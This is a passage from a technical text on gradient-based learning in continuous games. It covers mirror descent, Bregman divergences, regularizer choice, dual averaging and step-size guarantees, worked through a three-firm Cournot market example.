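This is the gap at p between h and its tangent at x. Strong convexity makes the gap at least (K/2)‖p − x‖², so it is zero only when p = x. Unlike a distance, it can change when p and x are swapped. For h(x) = x log x, the divergence is p log(p/x) + x − p, which is about 0.31 when x = 2 and p = 1, and about 0.39 when x = 1 and p = 2.

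The prox-mapping P_x(y) is the point that a player reaches from x by stepping along a vector y:

P_x(y) = argmin { ⟨y, x − x'⟩ + D(x', x) }.

When y = γv_i(x), this is the maximisation above multiplied by −γ. In this notation, the recursion of Bravo and colleagues is X_{n+1} = P_{X_n}(γ_n v̂_n), where v̂_n is the joint gradient or an estimate of it. Each player can solve their own part alone because the penalty is a sum over players and nobody's allowed actions depend on anyone else's.

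A single inequality explains why the step tends to help. For any allowed profile p,

D(p, x⁺) ≤ D(p, x) + γ⟨v(x), x − p⟩ + γ²‖v(x)‖²/(2K).

Let p be the equilibrium x⋆. In a variationally stable game, the middle term is then negative away from equilibrium, so it reduces the divergence. The last term, which bounds the overshoot, shrinks with γ², while the middle term shrinks only with γ, so a short enough step from any given non-equilibrium profile brings the players closer to x⋆. If the game satisfies Rosen's condition only with weights λ_i, the same argument works for the weighted sum of the players' divergences.

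Convergence proofs therefore track D(x⋆, X_n). If it goes to zero, the lower bound above forces the actions X_n to converge to x⋆. The converse, that D(p, X_n) goes to zero whenever X_n approaches a point p, is an extra assumption called Bregman reciprocity. Bravo and colleagues need it to complete their proof. They first show that D(x⋆, X_n) converges to some limit, then that X_n approaches x⋆ along a subsequence of rounds. By reciprocity, D(x⋆, X_n) goes to zero along that subsequence, so its limit must be zero.

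### Projection as a special case

The simplest regularizer is h(x) = ‖x‖²/2, with D(p, x) = ‖p − x‖²/2 and K = 1. Multiplying the player's objective by γ and completing the square gives

γ⟨v_i, x'_i − x_i⟩ − ‖x'_i − x_i‖²/2 = γ²‖v_i‖²/2 − ‖x'_i − (x_i + γv_i)‖²/2.

Only the last term depends on x'_i. The best choice is the allowed action nearest to x_i + γv_i, so the mirror step is an ordinary gradient step followed by a projection. For the action sets in the earlier examples, the projection of a tentative action y has a simple form:

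| Allowed actions | Component s of the projection of y |
|---|---|
| Non-negative | max(y_s, 0) |
| Between limits a_s and b_s | min(max(y_s, a_s), b_s) |
| Non-negative, total exactly r | max(y_s − τ, 0), with τ chosen to make the total r |
| Non-negative, total at most r | max(y_s, 0) if these add up to at most r; otherwise as in the row above |

So a Cournot firm without a capacity limit replaces x_i by max(x_i + γv_i, 0). In the first two rows, each component has its own limits and the squared distance is a sum over components, so the player can treat each component separately.

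With a budget, the projection of each component depends on the others. Suppose a bidder with a budget of 4 arrives at tentative bids of 3, 2.4 and 0.2, which total 5.6. At the nearest affordable point, moving a little money between two positive bids cannot reduce the distance, so all positive bids are the same amount τ below their tentative values. Cutting all three bids equally would require τ = 1.6/3 ≈ 0.53, which is more than the smallest bid, so that bid goes to zero. The other two total 5.4 and must each fall by (5.4 − 4)/2 = 0.7, which gives projected bids of 2.3, 1.7 and 0.

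With many components, one can find τ by sorting the tentative values from largest to smallest and computing (sum of the k largest − r)/k for each k. The threshold τ is the number computed for the largest k at which the k-th value exceeds that number. Sonin and colleagues use this threshold in their investment game and note that the players' projections can run in parallel.

### The three-firm market by hand

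Suppose the firms start at (1, 1, 1) with a step size of 0.2. Total output is 3 and the price is 7, so the gradients are 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, 7 − 2 − 1 = 4 and 7 − 7 − 1 = −1. Each firm adds 0.2 times its gradient to its output, so the new outputs are (2, 1.8, 0.8). The first four rounds are as follows.

| Round | Price at start | Gradients | Tentative outputs | Projected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
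| 1 | 7 | (5, 4, −1) | (2, 1.8, 0.8) | (2, 1.8, 0.8) |
| 2 | 5.4 | (2.4, 1.6, −2.4) | (2.48, 2.12, 0.32) | (2.48, 2.12, 0.32) |
| 3 | 5.08 | (1.6, 0.96, −2.24) | (2.8, 2.312, −0.128) | (2.8, 2.312, 0) |
| 4 | 4.888 | (1.088, 0.576, −2.112) | (3.018, 2.427, −0.422) | (3.018, 2.427, 0) |

In the third round, firm 3 is producing 0.32 units, and the gradient step would cut that by 0.448. Output cannot be negative, so the update sets it to zero, the nearest allowed value.

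The update projects onto the allowed actions in every round, so firms 1 and 2 always respond to the price that results from firm 3's actual output. Clipping the unconstrained solution to (4, 3, 0) gave the wrong answer earlier because it happened only once, at the end.

Firm 3 could also start producing again. Its gradient at zero output is 3 − Q, which would become positive as soon as total output Q fell below 3 units.

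From the fourth round on, only firms 1 and 2 change their outputs. Each round multiplies the error in their combined output by 0.4 and the error in the difference between their outputs by 0.8, so the combined output converges much faster. After 20 rounds the outputs are (3.328, 2.339, 0), compared with (3.333, 2.333, 0) at equilibrium.

### Why the step stops only at an equilibrium

In a concave game, a projected step leaves a profile unchanged if and only if the profile is a Nash equilibrium, whatever the positive step size. The proof uses a geometric fact about projections: an allowed point p is the projection of z exactly when

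⟨z − p, y − p⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed y.

To verify this, move from p a fraction t of the way towards y. The squared distance to z becomes

‖z − p‖² − 2t⟨z − p, y − p⟩ + t²‖y − p‖².

If the inner product were positive for some allowed y, a small t would give an allowed point closer to z than p is, so p could not be the projection. If it is never positive, setting t = 1 shows that no allowed y is closer to z than p is.

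Now let z = x + γv(x) and p = x. The projected step leaves the profile x unchanged exactly when γ⟨v(x), y − x⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed y. Dividing by γ gives the variational inequality from the first section, whose solutions are the equilibria of a concave game. Sonin and colleagues prove the result this way for their investment game, but the argument does not depend on their payoffs.

Players can use different step sizes because each player's condition holds or fails separately. The step size does affect whether the players reach the equilibrium, as the next section explains. The result also makes the residual, the distance between a profile and its projected step, a natural test of a computed answer.

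Without concavity, the fixed points are the profiles that satisfy the first-order condition, and these need not be equilibria.

### Other regularizers near zero

For non-negative quantities, the two best-known alternatives to the squared norm are the entropy h(x) = x log x and the log barrier h(x) = −log x. If the new action is positive and no upper limit binds, the derivative of the player's objective must be zero there, which gives h'(x⁺) = h'(x) + γv. The entropy has h'(x) = 1 + log x, so its update is multiplicative:

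x⁺ = x exp(γv).

The log barrier has h'(x) = −1/x, so its update acts on the reciprocal:

1/x⁺ = 1/x − γv.

Firm 3 shows how much the choice matters when the equilibrium action is zero. Its gradient approaches −8/3 as the market settles. With a step size of 0.2, γv is then about −0.533. Projection subtracts 0.533 units per round until it reaches zero, entropy multiplies the output by exp(−0.533), or about 0.59, and the log barrier adds 0.533 to the reciprocal, so the output after t rounds is roughly 1.9/t. Starting from one unit and holding the gradient at −8/3, the firm would produce:

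| Regularizer | After 1 round | After 2 | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm (projection) | 0.467 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.587 | 0.344 | 0.0048 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Log barrier | 0.652 | 0.484 | 0.158 | 0.018 |

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2022) prove in *The rate of convergence of Bregman proximal methods* that this pattern holds generally for components that are zero at the solution and have a strictly negative gradient there. Projection makes such a component exactly zero after finitely many steps, and entropy shrinks it geometrically. The fractional powers, which use −x^q with q between 0 and 1, up to scaling and a linear term, lie between entropy and the log barrier and shrink the component like 1/t^(1/(1−q)). As q approaches zero, this rate approaches the log barrier's 1/t. The theorem requires the players to start close enough to the solution and take small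 enough steps. It also requires the joint gradient to be Lipschitz and satisfy a version of strong monotonicity around the solution.

Convergence is slower if the gradient at zero is also zero. Suppose firm 3's unit cost were 13/3, the equilibrium price without firm 3, instead of 7. With its rivals held at their equilibrium outputs, its gradient would be −2x_3, which shrinks as its output falls. Projection would multiply the output by 0.6 each round, while entropy would reduce it more slowly, like 2.5/t, and the log barrier more slowly still, like 1.1/√t.

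Azizian and colleagues explain these differences by how fast D(0, x) vanishes as x approaches zero. They measure this with the Legendre exponent, which they introduced in *The Last-Iterate Convergence Rate of Optimistic Mirror Descent in Stochastic Variational Inequalities* (2021). It is the smallest β between 0 and 1 for which D(p, x) is at most a constant times |x − p| to the power 2(1 − β) near p. For the squared norm, D(0, x) = x²/2, so β = 0 and the divergence from the solution falls geometrically. For entropy, D(0, x) = x, so β = 1/2. When β is strictly between 0 and 1, the divergence is generally guaranteed only to fall like t^(1−1/β), which for entropy is 1/t. At a positive action both regularizers have β = 0, so entropy is slower only when the solution is on the boundary.

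The log barrier does not fit this scheme because it is infinite at zero. D(0, x) is therefore infinite for every positive x, so Bregman reciprocity fails at an equilibrium where a firm produces nothing. The barrier also violates Bravo and colleagues' assumption that h is continuous on the whole action set.

### Starting at zero and stepping too far

The entropy update multiplies each quantity by a factor, so a quantity that starts at zero stays at zero. This creates fixed points that are not equilibria. For example, three firms that start at (0, 0, 0) stay there even though their gradients are 9, 8 and 3. Every quantity must therefore start strictly positive.

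The entropy step can also be slow when it starts very near zero. Chen, Li and So (2024) show this in *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms* with a problem that amounts to dividing one unit of money between two projects. The first project pays 1 per unit and the second pays nothing, so all the money should go to the first. Each entropy step multiplies the ratio of the first investment to the second by exp(γ). If the investor starts with a millionth of the money in the first project and γ is 0.2, reaching an even split takes about 69 rounds. Projection moves a tenth of the money each round and takes five. For any number of rounds, there is a starting point from which the entropy method keeps nearly all the money in the second project for at least that long.

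Chen and colleagues also constructed a nonconvex problem in which the method starts well away from the boundary but still approaches a wrong point on it, while projection moves toward the global optimum. Since the steps become tiny near such a point, small steps are poor evidence that an entropy method has converged.

These regularizers cause difficulty at large actions, where their curvature shrinks. The second derivative of x log x is 1/x, so the entropy is strongly convex with K = 1/C on actions from 0 to C, but no positive K works for all non-negative actions. For a capacity of 10 units, K is 0.1, and the overshoot term in the inequality above is ten times as large as for projection at the same step size. Without a capacity limit, the entropy step still exists for every gradient, but this inequality no longer bounds its overshoot.

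With the log barrier, the step can be undefined. In the first round of the three-firm run, firm 1 has an output of 1 and a gradient of 5, so γv = 1 and the update gives 1/x⁺ = 1 − 1 = 0. No finite output satisfies this, because the expression the firm maximises reduces to log x', which grows without limit. A capacity limit of 10 makes the step well defined, but firm 1 then jumps from 1 unit to 10. In the same round, projection takes it to 2 units and entropy to 2.72.

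Juditsky and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the regularizer's derivative to take every real value, which −1/x does not do because it is always negative. Chen and colleagues require either a compact action set or a penalty that eventually outgrows the linear gain.

Projection is the natural default for quantities that may be zero at equilibrium. It can set idle players' actions to exactly zero, can start anywhere, and doesn't need an upper limit on actions to be well defined. Entropy has an advantage under budgets because it doesn't need a threshold. It multiplies all tentative bids by the same factor to meet the budget, whereas projection subtracts the same amount from each and sets any negative results to zero. With entropy, the tentative bids of 3, 2.4 and 0.2 become about 2.14, 1.71 and 0.14, so all remain positive.

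With the right regularizer, the error bounds for problems with very many components can also be almost independent of the number of components. Azizian and colleagues caution that these bounds apply to the average of the iterates, not the latest one. Some of the payoff-only methods described later rely on the log barrier to keep experimental actions inside the allowed set.

### Mirror descent and dual averaging

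A closely related method, dual averaging, differs in what the player remembers between rounds. In projected mirror descent, the next step starts from the projected action. In dual averaging, the player keeps a running score θ_i, adds each new gradient step to it, and projects only to decide what to play:

θ_i ← θ_i + γv_i(x), then x_i = projection of θ_i.

For a general regularizer, the player chooses the action that maximises ⟨θ_i, x_i⟩ − h(x_i). *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses the more common name for this family of methods, "follow the regularized leader". *Convex Optimization* calls it "lazy" mirror descent, as opposed to the "greedy" version that projects before every step.

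In the three-firm run, both methods produce the same outputs in every round, but under dual averaging firm 3's score keeps falling after its output reaches zero, from −0.128 after round 3 to −0.55 after round 4 and about −9 after round 20. If firm 3's unit cost then drops from 7 to 1, its gradient at zero output becomes 13/3 − 1 = 10/3. Mirror descent has it producing 0.67 units in the next round. Under dual averaging, its score rises by only 0.67 per round, so its output stays at zero until the fourteenth round after the drop.

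A long memory can also help. Juditsky and colleagues note that dual averaging has better averaging properties when gradients are noisy and suits problems distributed over many machines. They add that mirror descent has better convergence rates in some settings, such as when the objective is smooth. With entropy and no upper limits, the two methods are the same, because log x_i stores the sum of all past gradient steps.

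The distinction matters when applying a theorem, because Mertikopoulos and Zhou's convergence results are for dual averaging, while Bravo and colleagues' and Sonin and colleagues' are for mirror descent.

### Simultaneous and sequential updates

In all the updates above, every player computes a gradient at the same profile, and then all players move simultaneously. A program that overwrites the firms' outputs one at a time runs a different algorithm. From (1, 1, 1), firm 1 would still go to 2 units, but firm 2 would then see a lower price and go to 1.6 instead of 1.8, and firm 3 would go to 0.48 instead of 0.8. Both versions have the same fixed points, because the order of updates doesn't matter at a profile that no player wants to leave. The convergence guarantees do not automatically carry over to the sequential version, and Sonin and colleagues stress that their proof requires every player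 to respond to the same profile.

In two-player zero-sum games, having the players update in turn can improve the guarantees. *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating Mirror Descent* (Nan and Kroer, 2026) proves that when the payoff is linear in each player's action, a step size of order 1/log T keeps the players' combined regret over T rounds from growing faster than log T. This holds under conditions on the regularizer that entropy on a fixed budget satisfies. The players' average actions are then within order (log T)/T of equilibrium, measured by their total gain from deviating. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) gives the classical bound for simultaneous updates as order 1/√T. Both bounds apply to the average actions. Nan and Kroer note that when actions are unconstrained, simultaneous gradient steps in these games diverge, while alternating steps stay bounded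 but do not converge.

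## Exact gradients: choosing the step size and what it guarantees

Even with exact gradients, players can fail to reach the equilibrium if their steps are too large. In a strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz joint gradient, play converges to the equilibrium at a geometric rate if the constant step size is small enough. Outside this class, players may need step sizes that shrink over time. Play then still converges to an equilibrium in many games, but no general convergence rate is known.

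### Constant steps in strongly monotone games

The proof rests on the fact that projection never increases the distance between two points. Let p and q be the projections of y and z onto the allowed set. The inequality for projections in the previous section gives ⟨y − p, q − p⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨z − q, p − q⟩ ≤ 0. Adding the two and rearranging gives

‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨y − z, p − q⟩ ≤ ‖y − z‖ ‖p − q‖,

so ‖p − q‖ is at most ‖y − z‖.

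Now let all players use projection with the same constant step size γ. The next profile x⁺ is the projection of x + γv(x), and the equilibrium x⋆ is the projection of x⋆ + γv(x⋆), because the update leaves it unchanged. Write d = x − x⋆ and w = v(x) − v(x⋆). Then

‖x⁺ − x⋆‖² ≤ ‖d + γw‖² = ‖d‖² + 2γ⟨w, d⟩ + γ²‖w‖² ≤ (1 − 2γm + γ²L²)‖d‖².

The term −2γm comes from strong monotonicity, which pulls the players towards equilibrium, and the term γ²L² bounds the overshoot. Each round multiplies the squared distance by at most the factor, which is below 1 exactly when γ is less than 2m/L². It is smallest at γ = m/L², where it equals 1 − m²/L². Lin and colleagues trace this geometric rate to the classical literature on variational inequalities.

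The step-size limit 2m/L² cannot be raised without further information about the game. For example, suppose two players may choose any real numbers and have payoffs −x_1²/2 + √15 x_1x_2 and −x_2²/2 − √15 x_1x_2. The equilibrium is (0, 0), with m = 1 and L = 4, and each step multiplies the squared distance to it by exactly 1 − 2γ + 16γ². At γ = 0.2 this factor is 1.24, so the players move away from the equilibrium. They converge only if γ is below 0.125, which equals 2m/L².

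### Longer steps in games with a potential

The three-firm market also has m = 1 and L = 4, yet it converged in the previous section with a step size of 0.2. The difference is that the market has a concave potential, which makes its Jacobian symmetric.

In such a game w = −Ad, where A is the average of −J along the segment from x⋆ to x. This matrix is symmetric, with all its eigenvalues between m and L. Before projection, the step turns d into (I − γA)d, which multiplies the component of d along each eigenvector by 1 minus γ times the eigenvalue. The distance to equilibrium therefore shrinks at least by the factor

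max(|1 − γm|, |1 − γL|),

which is below 1 whenever γ is less than 2/L. The best choice is γ = 2/(m + L), with a factor of (L − m)/(L + m).

For the three-firm market, this raises the step-size limit from 0.125 to 0.5. The general bound guarantees that the distance falls by a factor of 1,000 within 215 rounds at its best step size, 0.0625. The bound for potential games guarantees the same reduction within 14 rounds at a step size of 0.4.

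Once firm 3 is idle, we can follow the other two exactly. Each round multiplies the error in their combined output by 1 − 3γ and the error in the difference between their outputs by 1 − γ:

| Step size γ | Multiplier for combined output | Multiplier for the difference | Behaviour near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 0.8125 | 0.9375 | Steady approach |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Steady approach |
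| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Slight overshoot, fast convergence |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.4 | Shrinking oscillation |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | 0.3 | Growing oscillation |

A step size of 0.6 is above the guaranteed limit, but play still converges from nearby starting points because the market without firm 3 has L = 3 and a limit of 2/3. The guaranteed limit is lower because it must also cover starting points from which all three firms are active.

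With a step size of 0.7, an error of 0.01 in total output takes 49 rounds to grow past 1, and the oscillation stays bounded only because outputs cannot be negative. From (1, 1, 1), total output swings more widely each round until all three firms produce nothing after round 6. The price is then 10 and the gradients are 9, 8 and 3, so the firms jump to 6.3, 5.6 and 2.1 units. The price falls to −4, and the next gradient step would make every output negative, so projection sets them all to zero again and the two-round cycle repeats forever.

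### More players, shorter steps

A firm that responds to a high price by producing more lowers the price for everyone. If many firms respond at once, their combined response overshoots even when each individual step is modest. In linear Cournot competition L = b(N + 1), so the safe step size shrinks as the number of firms grows. With b = 1, the limits and the rounds that guarantee a thousandfold reduction in distance at the best step size are:

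| Firms | L | General limit 2m/L² | Rounds | Potential limit 2/L | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.125 | 215 | 0.5 | 14 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.02 | 1,375 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.0002 | about 138,000 | 0.02 | 346 |

For large markets it is therefore well worth checking whether the Jacobian is symmetric.

When payoffs are quadratic, L is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a vector. *Learning Parametric Monotone Games* (2026) uses this formula for games fitted to data, and bounds L for more complicated payoffs by summing bounds for their parts.

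These constants describe the worst case over all allowed actions, and conditions near the equilibrium can be far better. In the contest with an entry barrier of 0.1, L/m is about 28,000, so the general bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after around 11 billion rounds. At the equilibrium, however, the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues of about −2.9 and −3.9, so once the players are close, a step size of 0.3 removes more than four fifths of the remaining distance every round.

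The proofs above use projection. For other regularizers, Azizian and colleagues prove convergence with a constant step of at most m/(8L²), if K = 1 and the players start close enough to the equilibrium. With m = 1 and L = 4, this limit is 1/128, a sixteenth of the general limit for projection.

### Cocoercive games

Cocoercivity explains both limits. If ⟨w, d⟩ ≤ −κ‖w‖², the first steps of the contraction proof give

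‖x⁺ − x⋆‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − γ(2κ − γ)‖w‖²,

so the players never move away from an equilibrium if γ is at most 2κ. A strongly monotone game has κ = m/L², which gives the limit 2m/L². A game with a concave potential has κ = 1/L, which gives 2/L. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, cite this second value as a standard theorem. It holds even if the potential is not strictly concave.

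Their example is a game in which player i gains φx_i from acting but every player loses (g/2)(Σ_j x_j)². Every profile with a total of φ/g is an equilibrium, and L = gN again grows with the number of players. With two players, φ = 6 and g = 1, both gradients equal 6 minus the total. If the players start at (1, 2) with a step size of 0.25, each round halves the error in the total and leaves the difference between the actions unchanged, so the actions converge to (2.5, 3.5). If the players started with a different difference between their actions, they would reach a different equilibrium.

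Lin and colleagues proved that constant step sizes up to κ work in every cocoercive game that has an equilibrium and no constraints on actions. Without constraints, every gradient is zero at equilibrium, so they measure progress by ‖v(x_t)‖².

First, the squared gradient norms have a finite sum. By the inequality above, each round reduces the squared distance to a fixed equilibrium by at least γκ‖v(x_t)‖², and the total reduction cannot exceed the squared distance at the start.

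Second, the gradient norm never rises. The players move by γv(x_t), so cocoercivity limits how the gradient can change between x_t and x_{t+1}. With Δ = v(x_{t+1}) − v(x_t), it gives

‖v(x_{t+1})‖² ≤ ‖v(x_t)‖² − (2κ/γ − 1)‖Δ‖².

The squared gradient norm in round 2T − 1 is therefore no larger than in any round from T to 2T − 1, so T times its value is at most the sum over those rounds. That sum tends to zero as T grows, because the whole series has a finite sum. The squared gradient norm is therefore o(1/T), meaning it falls faster than 1/T. This guarantee applies to the last iterate, but it doesn't bound how quickly the players approach the set of equilibria.

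Lin and colleagues leave games with constraints to further work. There the gradient is the wrong measure, since an idle firm's gradient need not approach zero. But with exact gradients, we can adapt their argument by using the size of the projected step instead. The inequality ‖p − q‖² ≤ ⟨y − z, p − q⟩ from the start of this section gives

‖x⁺ − x⋆‖² ≤ ‖x − x⋆‖² − (1 − γ/(2κ))‖x⁺ − x‖².

If γ is below 2κ, the squared step lengths have a finite sum. The steps also never get longer, because the update does not increase the distance between any two profiles, including x_t and x_{t+1}. Together, these two facts imply that the squared length of step T is o(1/T).

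This also provides a simple test during a run. If a step with constant γ is ever longer than the one before, γ is above 2κ. In the three-firm market with γ = 0.7, the first three steps have lengths 4.54, 4.22 and 4.95, so the third step is enough to show that γ is above 2κ. However, steps that keep getting shorter do not prove that γ is safe everywhere.

### Different steps for different players

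The players don't have to agree on a step size. Suppose player i uses γ_i. Each player projects separately, so we can divide each player's squared distance by γ_i before adding them up:

Σ_i ‖x_i⁺ − x⋆_i‖²/γ_i ≤ Σ_i ‖d_i‖²/γ_i − (2κ − max_i γ_i)‖w‖².

The weighted distance falls whenever the largest step size is below 2κ. For example, the three firms could use step sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45. Each firm still needs a rough estimate of κ, which depends on how many rivals it has.

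The same method works for games that satisfy Rosen's condition only with unequal weights, which are not rare. For the Cournot market in which firm i's output lowers the price by b_i per unit, Mertikopoulos and Zhou drew the b_i at random between 0 and 1, and the matrix test with equal weights succeeded in only 65% to 75% of cases. In the earlier example with b = (1, 20), multiplying each firm's squared distance by b_i makes the Jacobian symmetric in the rescaled coordinates, with eigenvalues of about −1.5 and −40.5, so any common step size below 2/40.5, or about 0.049, leads to equilibrium. The weighted distance falls in every round, even if the ordinary distance rises in some rounds.

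Players who also update at different times need a stronger condition. *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* (2025) assumes "quasidominance", which requires each player's own action to affect their gradient more than the rivals' actions do together. Formally, there must be positive numbers r_i with

r_i μ_i > Σ_{j≠i} r_j L_ij for every player i,

where μ_i is the curvature of player i's payoff in their own action and L_ij bounds how fast player i's gradient changes with player j's action. In linear Cournot competition μ_i = 2b and L_ij = b. Adding the inequalities over all firms shows that they can hold only if N − 1 is less than 2. The condition therefore covers two firms but not three.

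### Shrinking steps in strictly monotone games

A strictly monotone game may have no modulus m, and its gradient may have no Lipschitz constant. Constant steps can then fail, but the players still converge to the equilibrium if their action sets are compact, their gradients are continuous, and their step sizes γ_n tend to zero while adding up to infinity. This holds for any regularizer that meets the conditions of the previous section, including Bregman reciprocity.

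It treats the divergence D_n = D(x⋆, X_n) as an energy that the players lose on their way to equilibrium. Define the gap g(x) = ⟨v(x), x⋆ − x⟩, which strict monotonicity makes positive everywhere except at x⋆, and let V be the largest norm of the joint gradient on the action set. The inequality for the mirror step becomes

D_{n+1} ≤ D_n − γ_n g(X_n) + γ_n²V²/(2K).

Choose any small energy level ε. By Bregman reciprocity, profiles with an energy of at least ε/2 keep some minimum distance from x⋆. The gap is continuous and the set is compact, so at all these profiles it is at least some positive number c. Now wait until the steps are so small that the last term is at most γ_n c/2 and also at most ε/2. From then on there are two cases:

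- If D_n is at least ε/2, the energy falls by at least γ_n c/2.
- If D_n is below ε/2, the energy may rise, but not above ε.

The first case cannot continue forever, because the step sizes sum to infinity and the energy cannot become negative. So the energy eventually drops below ε/2 and never exceeds ε afterwards. Since ε was arbitrary, D_n tends to zero and the actions converge to x⋆.

### What the conditions do

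If the step sizes have a finite sum, the players may stop short of an equilibrium. For example, suppose a single player with payoff −x²/2 starts at x = 1 and uses steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The action approaches 1/2, although the optimum is zero. Step sizes with an infinite sum prevent this. In a concave game, they also ensure that if play converges, it converges to an equilibrium, as Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove for dual averaging.

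Step sizes that tend to zero limit the overshoot. With exact gradients they can shrink slowly, and γ_n = 1/n^β works whenever 0 < β ≤ 1. They need to shrink faster when the gradients have random errors.

Compactness keeps the gradients bounded. A player with payoff −x⁴/4 and no limits on x has the gradient −x³. Starting from x = 3 with steps of 1/n, the player moves to −24, then to 6,888, and keeps getting further from the maximum at 0.

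The proof uses only the fact that the gap is positive away from x⋆, so it also works for variationally stable games. *Mirror descent learning in continuous games* announces this result for mirror descent, and Mertikopoulos and Zhou prove it for dual averaging. They extend it to games with a set of equilibria, such as those with a potential that is concave but not strictly concave. They also show that players converge to an equilibrium that is only locally stable if the players start nearby and take small enough steps.

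Dual averaging needs a different energy because the divergence depends only on the players' actions and ignores their scores. Mertikopoulos and Zhou use the Fenchel coupling,

F(p, θ) = h(p) + h*(θ) − ⟨θ, p⟩,

where h*(θ) is the largest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ − h(x) over allowed actions x. In the previous section, firm 3 had a score of about −9 when its unit cost fell to 1. Its new equilibrium output is 2.5, while its actual output is zero. The squared-norm divergence is 3.1 and does not change as long as the firm is idle. The Fenchel coupling starts at about 25.6 and falls as the score rises, so it registers progress that the firm's output does not yet show.

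### Why strict monotonicity gives no rate

The gap g can be arbitrarily small, so convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For example, suppose three players, each in a single-player game, start at x = 1 and use a constant step of 0.1, with payoffs of −x²/2, −x⁴/4 and −x¹²/12. All three games are strictly monotone, but only the first is strongly monotone. For the other two, a lemma by Azizian and colleagues shows that an update of the form x − λx^{1+r} shrinks small actions like (λrt)^{−1/r} after t rounds. To get from 1 to 0.1, the first player needs 22 rounds, the second about 500 and the third about ten billion. Higher powers take even longer, so no single rate holds for all strictly monotone games.

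There is a rate for the average gap. Adding up the energy inequality over n rounds gives

Σ γ_k g(X_k) ≤ D_1 + (V²/(2K)) Σ γ_k².

Mertikopoulos and Zhou derive the corresponding bound for dual averaging. With a constant step of order 1/√n, chosen in advance for n rounds, the average gap is of order 1/√n. A small gap need not mean a small distance, so this bound is consistent with the example. In the game with payoff −x¹²/12, the gap at x = 0.1 is 10⁻¹².

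Shrinking steps can also be very slow in games where constant steps are fast. In the three-firm run from (1, 1, 1), the difference between the outputs of firms 1 and 2 starts at zero and should reach 1. A constant step size of 0.2 reduces the error, meaning the distance from 1, a thousandfold in 31 rounds. Steps of 0.2/√n take about 310 rounds, and steps of 0.2/n take about 5 × 10¹⁴ because the error then falls only like n^{−0.2}. Steps of c/n reduce the error in the slowest direction like n^{−cm}, so c should be at least 1/m. With exact gradients and a known Lipschitz constant, a constant step is the better choice.

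### Step sizes without known constants

In practice the players may not know m, L or κ. Lin and colleagues give a rule for unconstrained cocoercive games that adjusts the step size during the run. It keeps a number β and the running sum of past squared gradient norms, and uses

γ = 1/√(β + sum of past ‖v‖²).

Whenever the gradient norm rises, the rule multiplies β by a fixed factor greater than 1. The last iterate has the same o(1/T) guarantee as when κ is known.

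In the two-player example above, where the total should be 6, a constant step size of 1 would make the total jump between 3 and 9 forever. The adaptive rule with an initial step size of 1 makes the first jump, then cuts the step size to 0.23 and 0.16, and the step size settles near 0.15. However, the step size never grows, so if the players start where the gradient norm is 4,000, every step size after the first will be smaller than 1/4,000, even once the gradients have become small. Restarting the rule from the current profile fixes this.

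Each player also needs to know the gradients of all the others. A program that solves the whole game has these anyway, but competing firms do not. Jordan, Lin and Zhou (2023), in *Adaptive, Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Strongly Monotone and Exp-Concave Games*, object that players who could coordinate this closely would have no need to learn. Their own method, AdaOGD, lets each player choose a step size alone. In round t, the player draws a random whole number M_t from a geometric distribution with mean log(T + 10), where T is the planned number of rounds, and uses the step size

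√(1 + max(M_1, …, M_t))/(t + 1).

If the players knew m, they could use steps of about 1/(mt). The square root replaces the unknown 1/m with a number that tends to grow during the run and eventually becomes large enough. In strongly monotone games with compact action sets, the squared distance of the last iterate from equilibrium is of order (log T)³/T, even if the gradients are not Lipschitz.

The players do not need to know m, but the guarantee is weak when m is small, because the square root grows slowly. The regret bound that Jordan and colleagues prove for a single player contains the term exp(1/(m² log(T + 10))). For T = 10,000, this term is about 1.1 when m = 1, 52,000 when m = 0.1, and 10⁴⁷¹ when m = 0.01.

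*Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives methods for games that are only monotone. Their last iterate converges at a rate of o(1/√T) even when the Lipschitz constant L is unknown, and the gradient needs to be Lipschitz only locally. Extragradient methods compute a second gradient at a trial point in each round, so this guarantee does not carry over to the plain step.

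### Continuous time

If the steps become infinitely short and frequent, the overshoot disappears and so does the limit on the step size. Gao and Pavel (2020), in *Continuous-Time Convergence Rates in Potential and Monotone Games*, study dual averaging in continuous time. Each player's score changes at the rate γv_i(x), where γ is a speed, and the regularizer has a weight ε > 0. They assume that the game is strongly monotone relative to h:

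⟨v(x) − v(x'), x − x'⟩ ≤ −η(D(x, x') + D(x', x)) for some η > 0.

If every player's equilibrium action lies in the interior of their action set, then

D(x⋆, x(t)) ≤ exp(−γηt/ε) D(x⋆, x(0)).

For the squared norm, this condition is ordinary strong monotonicity with η = m. A strongly monotone game may not satisfy it for entropy, because entropy's curvature is unbounded near zero. The theorem does not cover the three-firm market, because firm 3 is idle at equilibrium, but it does cover the market of firms 1 and 2 alone.

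According to this formula, doubling the speed always halves the time to equilibrium. In discrete time, however, raising the step size from 0.35 to 0.7 turns fast convergence into a growing oscillation. Gao and Pavel warn that their rates do not indicate the rates of discrete algorithms.

They also analyse a discounted version in which old gradients fade from the score, which changes at the rate γ(v_i(x) − θ_i). This version converges even in some games that are not monotone, provided that ε is large enough, but it approaches the equilibrium of a modified game in which each player's payoff is u_i − εh_i. With the squared norm and ε = 0.1, firms 1 and 2 would settle at about 3.20 and 2.29 units instead of 3.33 and 2.33. A smaller ε reduces this error but may prevent convergence in games that are not monotone.

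## Games where the plain step circles or stops at the wrong point

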